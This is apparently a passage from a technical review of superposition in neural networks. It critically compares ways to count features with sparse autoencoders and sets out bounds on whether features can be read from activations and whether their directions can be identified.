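The dictionary size sets an upper limit on F. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, 28,665 (87%) were live, and a larger dictionary might well have had more. Without a second dictionary size to compare, it is hard to tell whether 28,665 describes the layer or the SAE.

However, most of the live latents contribute very little. Sarkar and Deka measured each latent's importance by its average squared activation and found that importance drops sharply near rank 3,000, after which thousands of latents have an importance of around one ten-millionth. Counting only the 3,000 or so latents before the drop would lower the critical width to at most 572. The threshold for calling a latent live can therefore also change the answer, despite the logarithm.

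Another difficulty is that several latents can describe one feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The circle is a single two-dimensional feature, but the SAEs could keep lowering their loss by splitting it among dozens of latents, each covering a short arc.

They then modeled an SAE that divides its latents between one such feature and many ordinary ones. A second latent for an ordinary feature doesn't reduce the loss, but every additional latent for the curved feature reduces it a little. Suppose that feature frequency falls with rank i as i^(−1−a), and that the loss on the curved feature falls with its number of latents n as n^(−b). If b is much smaller than a, most of the latents in a large dictionary go to the curved feature, because splitting it once more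 reduces the loss more than learning another rare feature does. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

This might happen in language models, but it hasn't been shown. Michaud and colleagues don't know a or b for real networks, and when they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the feature early. Still, a count of live latents can be too high by a large factor, as well as too low because of the dictionary's size.

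Using a layer's own SAE to test whether the layer is wide enough is also circular. If the layer is too narrow, some features are missing from its activations, so F leaves out the features whose absence the comparison is meant to detect. Sarkar and Deka have this problem when they apply the formula to the teacher, but not when they apply it to students, because the teacher's features are a reasonable list of what a student should keep.

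### How well the formula predicted losses

Sarkar and Deka first tested their formula on toy models, where F and p are known. They trained models in 48 configurations, with 10, 20 or 40 features and four levels of sparsity. At each width, they compared the loss with the total importance of the features that the model must drop according to the formula.

The abstract reports a median prediction accuracy above 93% at all levels of sparsity. The main text reports a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses and a "MAPE" of 93.9%. MAPE normally stands for mean absolute percentage error, so 93.9% would mean that predictions were wrong by almost the full size of the true value on average. The paper describes similar percentages as accuracy elsewhere, so the label may be a mistake. But Sarkar and Deka also write that the formula systematically overestimates the loss, which fits the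 reading of 93.9% as an error. The correlation fits either reading, because it would stay the same if every prediction were doubled.

The overestimates also matter because the theorem behind the formula is supposed to give a lower limit on the loss, and a lower limit can't be higher than the loss a model actually reaches.

The formula agrees best at a firing probability of 0.01, where agreement is also easiest to achieve. With at most 40 features, the formula gives a critical width below two, so it predicts no loss for any model with two or more dimensions. This is a weak test of a formula meant for layers with hundreds of features active at once.

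They then distilled Pythia-410M into five students with widths of 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024, all with 24 layers. The losses leveled off at 1.320, 1.008, 0.733, 0.652 and 0.586 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Wider students had lower losses, as the formula predicts, but almost any theory would predict this, since the students also grew from 18 million to 405 million parameters.

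To convert the formula's output to nats, Sarkar and Deka multiply it by a constant and add a baseline that doesn't depend on width. They set the baseline to the loss of the 1,024-wide student and fit the constant to the other students. A version that fits both the constant and the baseline explains 99.3% of the variation in the five losses. In this analysis, dropped features account for 56% of the loss at a width of 128 but 0.1% at 1,024. The widest student's loss is therefore not evidence that a width of 1,024 is too small, although Sarkar and Deka describe it as consistent with their critical width of 1,065.

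The step from 768 to 1,024 also offers little support, because the formula accounts for only 0.013 of the 0.066 nats by which the loss fell. A simple power law in the width, which uses no information from the SAE, fits the five losses slightly better, though it has three adjustable parameters.

Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations) for six broad concepts, such as French text or computer code. Even in the narrowest student, where the formula predicts that 88% of the features are lost, probe accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. They suggest that each broad concept depends on hundreds of fine-grained features, and that enough of these survive for the probes to work. This is plausible, but the probes would have given the same result if the student had kept most of its features. Checking whether individual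 features disappear in the predicted order would be a better test, which Sarkar and Deka leave to future work.

The method needs a trained teacher and a fitted SAE. With these, it can predict the relative losses of students before they are trained, but setting the scale of those losses requires training some of the students.

### An effective count from entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid the threshold for live latents by weighting each latent by how active it is. They add up the activations of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share pᵢ. (These are shares of activity, not firing probabilities.) They then compute the entropy of the shares and take its exponential:

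H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective features = e^H

If four latents have equal shares, e^H is exactly 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, e^H is about 1.2. Dividing e^H by the number of neurons in the layer gives their measure of superposition, which they interpret as the number of "virtual neurons" that each real neuron simulates. A value above 1 is meant to indicate superposition.

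This interpretation is too strong in both directions. Four features that a decoder must read independently and without interference need four dimensions, even if three of them carry only 1% of the activity each. The ratio can also exceed 1 in a layer whose features don't overlap. If a layer stores one feature along each neuron's axis and the features take both positive and negative values, an SAE with ReLU needs two latents for each feature, one per sign, so the ratio is 2. This layer's activations look the same as those of a layer that stores twice as many features in pairs that point in opposite directions, if the two features in a pair never occur together.

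The measure also provides no information about k. Ten thousand equally active latents give an e^H of 10,000 whether five or 500 of them are active on each input. e^H could replace F in the formula for the critical width, but L0, the more influential number, would still have to be estimated separately.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost complete. They calculated reference values from each model's weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on its activations and calculated the measure from the latents. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. The measure can therefore rank toy models by their degree of superposition, but a correlation doesn't show that the counts are right.

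The penalty λ again affects the result. Bereska and colleagues tested a 64-neuron network trained to tell whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of ones, and increased the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ at 0.1 or above, the effective count leveled off. With λ at 0.01, it kept growing as the SAE split features into ever finer parts, while a λ of 10 suppressed the features. They therefore advise using the measure to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as an absolute count.

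**Algorithmic tasks.** In small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, Bereska and colleagues found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The programs they started from had far more dimensions (45 for reversal). As they compressed the networks, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped rising. Further compression reduced the number of effective features, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this limit to a lack of sparsity, since reversing a sequence uses much the same features on every input. Their explanation agrees with the toy model, in which dense, independent features don't share dimensions, but they did not measure sparsity separately.

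**Changes during training.** Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the effective feature count by up to half in the bit-counting networks. This is probably because each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. In a network that learned modular addition, the count fell sharply when the network went from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones.

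**Pythia-70M.** Bereska and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on this small language model. The effective feature count was highest in the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons, and lowest in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again later. In one early MLP layer, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's main text gives an effective count of 5,600 for that layer, about 11 times the number of neurons, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times. The difference between the raw and effective counts shows how much the result depends on the treatment of rare latents.

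**Adversarial training.** Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. If so, training on such examples should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with several image classifiers and found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. The effective feature count as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers, but this rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

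Some results did not fit the pattern. Mild adversarial training sometimes raised the count and stronger training then lowered it. Some two-class networks also had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

In the adversarial experiments, the measured feature count changed by a factor of two or more depending on how the network was trained, even though the images, classes and width stayed the same. Part of the change could come from the SAEs, because a fixed λ penalizes small activations relatively more and adversarial training may change activation sizes. If the network's feature count really did change, anyone predicting superposition from data statistics alone could get the feature count wrong even with perfect knowledge of the data.

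The entropy measure cannot predict superposition in advance because it needs a trained network and a fitted SAE for every layer. Its absolute value is also only as reliable as the SAE's settings.

### Treating tokens as features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) count features without an SAE by treating each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature, so n is the vocabulary size. Each feature's direction is the matching row of the language model head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. By this count, Pythia-410M has 50,304 features in 1,024 dimensions, or about 49 per dimension.

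The study covered four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, each token's row had nonzero length. By the toy model's standard, every token is therefore represented, and all the models have strong superposition. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a language model must be able to produce every token in its vocabulary and so needs a usable row for each.

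Liu and colleagues also measured how often tokens occur, using a million tokens for each combination of four text collections and four vocabularies. A token's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/i, where i is its rank from most to least common. In the toy model with unequal frequencies, the split between stored and dropped features becomes unclear beyond about this rate of decline.

**Loss and width.** The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m, but this is also true of random directions, so it doesn't by itself show that training arranged the rows well. The loss is more informative. Liu and colleagues could turn superposition on or off in their version of the toy model by changing the weight decay. The loss was proportional to 1/m when superposition was strong and the frequencies were fairly even. Without superposition, it was proportional to the total frequency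 of the tokens that the model dropped.

With frequencies proportional to 1/i and a vocabulary of 50,000, the second rule predicts that doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss by only about 18%, compared with 50% under strong superposition. To see which rule real models follow, Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of all four families on four text collections with

loss = C/m^a + constant

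where C and a are the same for all models, and each of the 16 combinations of family and collection has its own constant. The constants allow for the fact that nobody can predict text perfectly. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 from published results for the Chinchilla models, another family. Both figures are much closer to the prediction for strong superposition.

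However, wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and depth can also lower the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two contributions may shrink at similar rates. Sarkar and Deka's student networks all had the same depth, and the power law fitted to their losses had an exponent of only 0.47. That fit uses just five points and measures how well a student imitates its teacher, so it doesn't refute the 0.91 figure. It is still a reason not to attribute all of that exponent to width.

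The two studies also place the Pythia models on different sides of the critical width. In the toy model, a loss proportional to 1/m is typical of layers wider than the critical width. Sarkar and Deka put Pythia-410M slightly below that width, and the smaller Pythia models are narrower still. The studies can disagree because one counts tokens and the other counts latents. The result for Pythia-410M was also within the margin of error.

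A token count covers only some of the features a language model represents. "Written in French" is a feature but not a token, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. They also don't measure k, the number of features active at once. One could argue that k = 1 at the output, because only the next token counts there. The formula for the critical width then gives ln(50,304), or about 11 dimensions, which every language model far exceeds. But activations in the middle of the network also carry information about the preceding text, and k is unknown there. The token count therefore cannot determine whether a middle layer is wide enough.

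This is the only one of the three approaches that supplies any inputs before training, because vocabulary size and token frequencies come from the text alone. Checking the overlaps and the loss requires trained models, but not SAEs.

### Working backwards from the loss

Guo and colleagues suggest that their theory could also be used to infer the number of features in natural language from how loss depends on width. In their toy model, this would be possible in principle. Well below the critical width, the loss is about (4/3)k/n, which gives the ratio of k to n. The loss curve bends at a width of roughly k ln(n/k), which then gives k and therefore n.

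Their loss of 0.0067 implies that k/n is 0.005 and ln(n/k) is 5.3. They classify all models of width 350 or more as fully representing the features. If we put the bend at that width, k is about 66 and n about 13,000, compared with true values of 50 and 10,000. This error would be acceptable for predicting whether a layer has room for its features, and the method would need only a series of narrow networks and no SAE.

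This calculation can't be applied directly to language models. Their loss measures errors in predicting the next token, not in reconstructing features, so its level doesn't directly give k/n. The losses that Liu and colleagues collected also follow nearly the same power law over the whole range of widths, with no clear bend from which to read k.

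## Checking that the features could be read if their directions were known

A layer can store every feature even if a decoder can't determine which ones are active on a given input. An SAE has to determine this while also finding the features' directions. It helps to separate the two tasks by first assuming that all n directions are known. If the features can't be read even then, an SAE won't read them either.

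Whether the features could be read if their directions were known depends on the decoder, and on whether it must work for every combination of k active features or only for most. The examples below use a layer of width m = 4,096 that stores n = 1,000,000 features, with k = 100 active on each input.

### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence of a set of unit-length directions is the largest overlap between any two of them:

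μ = max |wᵢ·wⱼ|, for i ≠ j

Orthogonal directions have a coherence of 0. When n is larger than m, the Welch bound, which also entered the derivation of the critical width, sets a minimum:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

To see why, take the n × n table of dot products between directions. Its diagonal consists of n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is at least n²/m, its value when m eigenvalues equal n/m. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n for the other n(n − 1) entries. Their average square is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest squared entry can't be below the average.

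When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m. For a width of 4,096 it is about 1/64, or 0.016. A set of directions reaches the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs overlap by the same amount and the directions cover all dimensions evenly, like the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. Such frames are rare, and none exists for exactly 1,000,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Random directions also typically overlap by about 1/64, but a million of them form 500 billion pairs, and the largest overlap among these is about 0.11.

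If the directions have coherence μ and at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, interference changes any reading by at most kμ. For on-off features, the two states can be told apart if the error is below ½. In the example, kμ is 1.6 for the best conceivable directions and 11 for random ones, so the bound doesn't guarantee a correct reading in either case. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every active feature has the maximum overlap with the target feature and that all the errors have the same sign.

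### One fixed linear map

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read all features to within a small error, on every input with at most k active. The designer may choose the feature directions and the reading directions separately. Random directions achieve this with a width of order k² log n, because they make the coherence small enough for the kμ guarantee. Garg and colleagues also prove that no design can do much better, since the width must be at least of order

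(k² / log k) × log(n/k)

In the example, the first expression is about 138,000 and the second is 20,000, both far above 4,096.

With these values of n and k, the lower bound applies only to permitted errors above 2.2, which are too large to be useful when feature strengths are at most 1. A direct calculation gives a firmer answer and also covers decoders that compare each reading with a threshold.

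Let qᵢⱼ be the response of reading i to feature j, scaled so that qᵢᵢ = 1. Positive responses to other features can raise the reading of an inactive feature, and negative ones can lower the reading of an active feature. A threshold fits between the two for every set of k on-off features only if the k − 1 largest responses in each row, ignoring signs and the diagonal, add up to less than 1. All remaining responses in the row are then below 1/(k − 1), so the squares of the row's off-diagonal responses add up to less than

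1 + n/(k − 1)²

This is 103 for k = 100. But the table of responses has rank at most m, and an argument like the one for the Welch bound shows that in some row these squares add up to at least n/m − 1, or 243. Both requirements can hold only if k is at most 65, so with 100 active features every design fails on some combination.

Features can be readable even if their directions are close together. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding the same long vector to every feature direction and a second vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction. The feature directions then point almost the same way, but the responses hardly change. Readability depends on how much each reading direction overlaps with the directions of the other features. High coherence in a dictionary is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the features are unreadable. The construction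 also explains why an SAE latent can have different encoder and decoder directions without either being wrong.

### Adding a ReLU

A linear decoder without a threshold also explains little of each feature's variance on average, only 0.4% in the example, because it recovers at most m independent features' worth of variance in total. A ReLU with a negative offset can set most of the small errors on inactive features to zero.

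Adding a ReLU and an offset to the decoder doesn't help in the worst case. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a feature's reading is higher on an input where it is inactive than on one where it is active, no offset can correct the error. Garg and colleagues use this argument to extend their lower bound to decoders with a ReLU and an offset, and the limit of 65 applies to these decoders too.

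In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analyze the toy model's readout, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), for on-off features. They count a reading as correct if the output is nonzero for exactly the active features, a set called the support. Their results differ greatly between worst-case and random supports.

**Worst-case supports.** If the readout must work for every support of up to k features, k can be at most of order √m, which is 64 in the example. Equiangular tight frames with more than m + 1 directions reach this order. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the exact limit for these frames is half of 1/μ after rounding. A frame of the example's size, if one existed, would have a limit of 32. For random directions, they guarantee success only up to order √(m/log n), or about 17 in the example.

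**Random supports.** If features fire independently and their directions are evenly spread with low coherence, the readout finds the right support with high probability for k up to order m/log n, which is about 297.

The difference arises because random errors partly cancel. Each active feature adds an error of about 1/√m. If all k errors have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, which stays below a fixed threshold only while k is at most of order √m. If the signs are random, the total is typically √k/√m, so k can grow almost in proportion to m. The logarithm is needed because all n readings must be correct.

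*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a similar result for linear readings. With random directions, a width of order k log n is enough to read any one support accurately with high probability, though not all supports at once.

### Solving for the active features on each input

The decoders so far read each feature separately. Sparse optimization instead looks for a small set of features that together explain the activation. Basis pursuit, for example, minimizes the total Σ|xᵢ| over all strengths x that satisfy Wx = h. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best matches h, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left.

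Fitting all the active features together can account for interference that would cause errors if each feature were read separately. If two different sets of 100 features could produce the same activation, subtracting one explanation from the other would give a combination of at most 200 directions that adds up to zero. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have no such combination, so the activation has only one explanation with 100 or fewer features, whichever features are active.

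This argument doesn't provide a practical decoder, because there are far too many sets to search and real activations contain noise. Compressed sensing solves both problems with a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. A matrix W has this property for sparsity s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, W roughly preserves the length of all sparse vectors. The difference between two inputs with k active features has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if the property holds for s = 2k, clearly different inputs produce clearly different activations. As Vompa explains, a constant below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every such input exactly when there is no noise, and with a limited error when there is some.

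Random directions have this property with high probability at widths of order k log(n/k). This is the same expression as for the critical width, and is about 921 in the example. Low coherence alone doesn't guarantee the property. The three directions in the plane are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero, so no δ below 1 works for s = 3.

### How secure the verdicts are

Ignoring constants, the example gives these results:

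| Decoder | Supports covered | Condition | Value for the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All | m at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) | 20,000 | Fails |
| ReLU readout, best directions | All | k at most √m | 64 | Fails |
| ReLU readout | Random | k at most m/log n | 297 | Passes |
| Sparse optimization | All | m at least k log(n/k) | 921 | Passes |

The two failures don't depend on the missing constants, because the direct calculation rules out any k above 65. The passes are less secure.

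The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for random supports has explicit constants, and with them it guarantees the right support on 99% of inputs only for k up to about 16, even if the coherence is as low as the Welch bound allows. Vompa's formula, which also has constants, requires about 15,300 dimensions at k = 100 to keep all errors below ½ with 99% probability.

Both results rely on conservative inequalities. Vompa also estimated failure rates by treating interference as normally distributed, and simulated layers with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The estimates were close to the simulated rates when failures were rare.

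The same approximation suggests that a decoder could list the example layer's active features with few mistakes, but would rarely get the whole list right. For active features of strength 1, interference has a standard deviation of √(k/m), or 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, about 4 of the 999,900 inactive features would appear active on a typical input, and about 3 of the 100 active ones would appear inactive. For the whole list to be right on 99% of inputs, k would have to be about 45 or less.

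Unequal strengths make detection much harder. If the strengths of active features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, as in the toy model of Guo and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 still gives about 5 false detections, but the decoder misses about 40 of the 100 active features. Most of the missed features are weak, and lowering the threshold to catch them would quickly add false detections.

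Sparse optimization has more room for error, since the constant in front of k log(n/k) could be as large as 4.4 before the layer became too narrow. However, random directions don't meet the condition δ < 0.41 at this width, because the squared length of a combination of a typical set of 200 can be 49% too large. The standard theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that basis pursuit will always find the correct explanation. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and without noise the correct explanation is still the only one with 100 or fewer features. The layer therefore passes this check based on the scaling law and uniqueness.

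### What an SAE's encoder can miss

A ReLU SAE's encoder is a one-step readout with freely chosen reading directions. An SAE with one latent per feature therefore can't identify every combination of more than 65 active features in the example, even if its decoder has all the right directions. This exact limit doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, because they adjust their threshold to each input, but they also rank features using one linear reading per feature.

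Amortized inference computes the code in one pass, which is faster than solving an optimization problem for each activation. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation.

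*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-step encoder can't do this if n is larger than m and any two features can be active together. The proof uses the responses qᵢⱼ again. When only feature i is active, its latent must return the correct strength, so qᵢᵢ = 1. When feature j is also active, latent i must return the same value, so qᵢⱼ = 0. Repeating this for every pair gives the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the responses pass through a layer of width m, so the rank can be at most m, which is less than n.

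For example, when two of the three features in the plane are equally active, the ReLU readout halves both strengths, while a decoder that finds the sparsest explanation with non-negative strengths recovers both correctly.

The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. It counts an encoder as failing unless it recovers exact strengths on all sparse inputs, so a small error on a rare combination is enough to fail. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that one-step encoders recover most random inputs when their weights start close to the true dictionary. In their synthetic tests, per-input optimization did recover the codes more accurately than an SAE's encoder.

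Results on real activations are mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three models with 16,896 latents each on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768:

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Per-input optimization | 0.070 | 19, after removing tiny values | about 0.6 |

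The interpretability score measures how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a short description. A more flexible encoder improved all three measures. Optimizing the codes separately for each input made them sparser, but the error was larger and interpretability did not improve. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the optimization well.

Vompa compared a TopK SAE with two designs that refine their codes in several steps. One corrects all its estimates together, and the other, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit. On the image model CLIP, both raised explained variance from 0.70 to about 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, explained variance was 0.999 for every design, so Vompa also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The increase was 0.10 with TopK and 0.04 with matching pursuit, but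 0.13 with sixteen steps of joint correction. Vompa attributes this to a few very large strengths in the language model's codes, which matching pursuit can subtract first.

In both studies, each encoder learned its own dictionary, so some of the differences may come from better or worse directions. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that the codes are closer to the network's real features.

Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a more powerful one might extract features that the network itself doesn't use. This concern is reasonable if the next layer also reads each feature with one linear map and a nonlinearity, since a feature that such a readout can't detect would be of little use to that layer. O'Neill and colleagues consider this view too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of computation. Vompa adds that transformers can, in principle, carry out iterative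 sparse decoding over several layers. It is unknown whether trained language models do this, so the SAE's one-step limit may or may not apply to the network too.

### Which assumptions hold in trained networks

The favorable results assume that the feature directions resemble random ones, that the set of active features is independent of those directions, and that inputs are exactly sparse. Researchers have partly checked the first assumption and found evidence against the second. The third is largely untested.

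**Random-like directions.** In the language models that Liu and colleagues studied, the average squared overlap between token directions was about what random directions would give. This average doesn't rule out small groups of directions with large overlaps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in dictionaries learned from vision models, the overlaps clustered tightly around zero for standard SAEs, but many were larger for MP-SAEs. The measured overlaps therefore depend on the type of SAE as well as on the network.

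The Babel function is a more informative measure. It gives the largest total overlap between one direction and any k others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that it determines the worst-case limit of their ReLU readout to within a factor of about two, so anyone with a dictionary can estimate that limit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the function to dictionaries from four vision models. MP-SAE's dictionaries had more total overlap than those of standard SAEs, but the latents it activated together overlapped little.

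These measurements describe learned dictionaries, which may differ from the network's own directions. Nobody can check the restricted isometry property by testing every set of 200 directions out of a million. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries meet such conditions.

**Independent supports.** Real features often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, but this alone need not make them unreadable. Vompa's guarantee holds for any fixed support (set of active features), including a group of related features, as long as their directions are random. Errors can build up when features that are active together also overlap with the same inactive feature. Ten active features that each have an overlap of 0.1 with it would raise its reading by 1, as much as if it were active. Prieto and colleagues found that training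 can produce this kind of clustering, since related words had similar directions in their narrow models. Calculations for random supports could therefore overestimate how well related features can be told apart.

**Exact sparsity.** Neither Vompa nor O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the features of a trained network are exactly zero on most inputs. An SAE's code can't show whether they are, because training forces most of its latents to zero. Many weak features would together cause substantial interference, even if each seemed negligible. If 10,000 more features were active at a strength of 0.1 in the example, they would contribute as much interference as the 100 strong ones, raising the standard deviation of the total from 0.16 to 0.22. At a threshold of 0.7, the number of false detections would rise from about 4 to almost 800.

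## Checking that activations determine the directions

An SAE receives only activations, so its success depends on whether they determine the feature directions. Features are identifiable if only one set of directions fits the data, up to order and scale. Changes of order and scale are harmless. For example, doubling a direction and halving its strengths changes neither the activations nor when each feature fires. Some other changes also preserve the activations but replace the features with different ones.

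### Why several dictionaries can fit the same data

Suppose "dog" has direction a and strength x, and "golden retriever", which fires only when "dog" does, has direction b and strength y. For any number λ,

xa + yb = (x + λy)a + y(b − λa)

The right-hand side describes a second dictionary that produces exactly the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses this identity to show what nested features leave undetermined. If λ is positive, both latents still fire on the right inputs, but the direction for "golden retriever" is wrong.

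A negative λ does more damage. With λ = −1, the first coefficient is x − y, which is zero for every golden retriever when the two strengths are equal. The result is feature absorption, in which a single latent in direction a + b represents golden retrievers. A sparsity penalty favors this because the true features would use two latents. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the more specific feature is sometimes the stronger one, which would make x − y negative and so impossible in a non-negative code.

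Two features that always fire together cause a similar problem. Their activations fill a wedge between the two directions, and any pair of directions in the same plane that encloses the wedge also fits the activations. A dictionary can also split one feature into several latents, such as "dog indoors" and "dog outdoors", with almost the same direction and without changing the reconstruction.

### The classical conditions

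Sparsity can rule out most alternative sets of directions. For example, suppose a layer has three dimensions and four features, two of which are active on each input. Activations from inputs with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin, and activations from inputs with features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1.

This argument needs three things:

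- **Sparse and varied supports.** If all the features were active at once, the inputs would fill the space instead of a few planes. If feature 1 only ever appeared with feature 2, there would be no second plane.
- **Enough samples.** A plane through the origin can be drawn through any two points, so only further points in the same plane are evidence of a shared pair of features.
- **A dictionary that keeps sparse codes apart.** Each activation must have only one sparse explanation, as in the last section.

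*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) is one of several papers that prove uniqueness under conditions of this kind when n and k are known. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) added an efficient algorithm for sparse strengths drawn at random, but their dictionary had only as many features as dimensions, so it had no superposition.

Peng and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to competing dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k features with non-negative strengths, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for vectors with 2k nonzero entries. The competitor must meet the same requirement at its own sparsity and reproduce every activation exactly. It then can't use fewer than k latents per input, and if it has fewer than n latents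 in total, it needs at least 2k on some inputs. If it has the same size and sparsity as the original, it is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues verified their proofs with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem also requires inputs that thoroughly cover every combination of k features. In the last section's example, with a million features and 100 active at once, there are about 10⁴⁴² combinations, and each needs infinitely many inputs. The theorem therefore describes the network's response to all possible inputs, not to a finite sample. It also doesn't apply to dictionaries with the same k but more than n latents, which have room for redundant latents.

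### An unknown number of features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove identifiability without assuming that n is known, including when n is greater than m. Instead of requiring every combination of features, they limit how often any two features occur together. Their conditions are:

1. The number of active features per input stays bounded as n grows.
2. Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
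3. For any two features, the share of one's occurrences that include the other is far below 1/√n.
4. All the feature directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Any other dictionary that fits the same data and meets the same conditions must then have nearly the same directions or split some of them into several. The true dictionary is the smallest of these. The main idea of the proof is that a suitable weighted combination of the samples approximates each feature's direction, because the other features active with it vary from one input to the next.

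The third condition is hard to meet. At n = 1,000,000, the threshold is one in a thousand. Independent features with k = 100 meet it, since each is present on only one input in 10,000. But a single nested pair breaks the condition, because a feature like "golden retriever" always occurs with "dog". A common feature also breaks it. If one text in a hundred is in French, independently of topic, then "written in French" accompanies 1% of the occurrences of each topic, which is ten times the threshold.

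Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time. The share of features that their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 1/16.

Chen and colleagues also analyze the training of a modified SAE with no sparsity penalty. The training algorithm adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires at a target frequency. For a simplified version with fixed offsets and randomly drawn feature directions, they prove that after a constant number of steps, each feature has a latent that points in almost exactly the same direction.

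This theorem also assumes that all features are equally common, up to logarithmic factors. The target frequency must be higher than the features' frequency but lower than both m/n and a second limit that matters when the layer is wide. If s features of equal strength are active on each input and the target frequency is f, the SAE needs roughly n(1/f)^s latents. For 384 features, with three active at a time and a target frequency of 0.01, that is 384 million latents.

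The theorem's width requirement is not a guide to how large an SAE should be, because the proof treats latents as learning independently. In practice, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, which makes other latents less likely to learn it. The requirement would exceed 10²⁰⁰ at k = 100, but the experiments needed no more than three latents per feature.

In experiments where half of the features were rarer than the rest, recovery dropped markedly once the rare features occurred less than about 30% as often as the common ones. A version of the method that gave groups of latents different target frequencies still recovered many rare features when they occurred less than 10% as often as the common ones.

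### Plain SAEs and extreme sparsity

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about standard SAEs. It studies an SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, has no offsets, and minimizes only reconstruction error.

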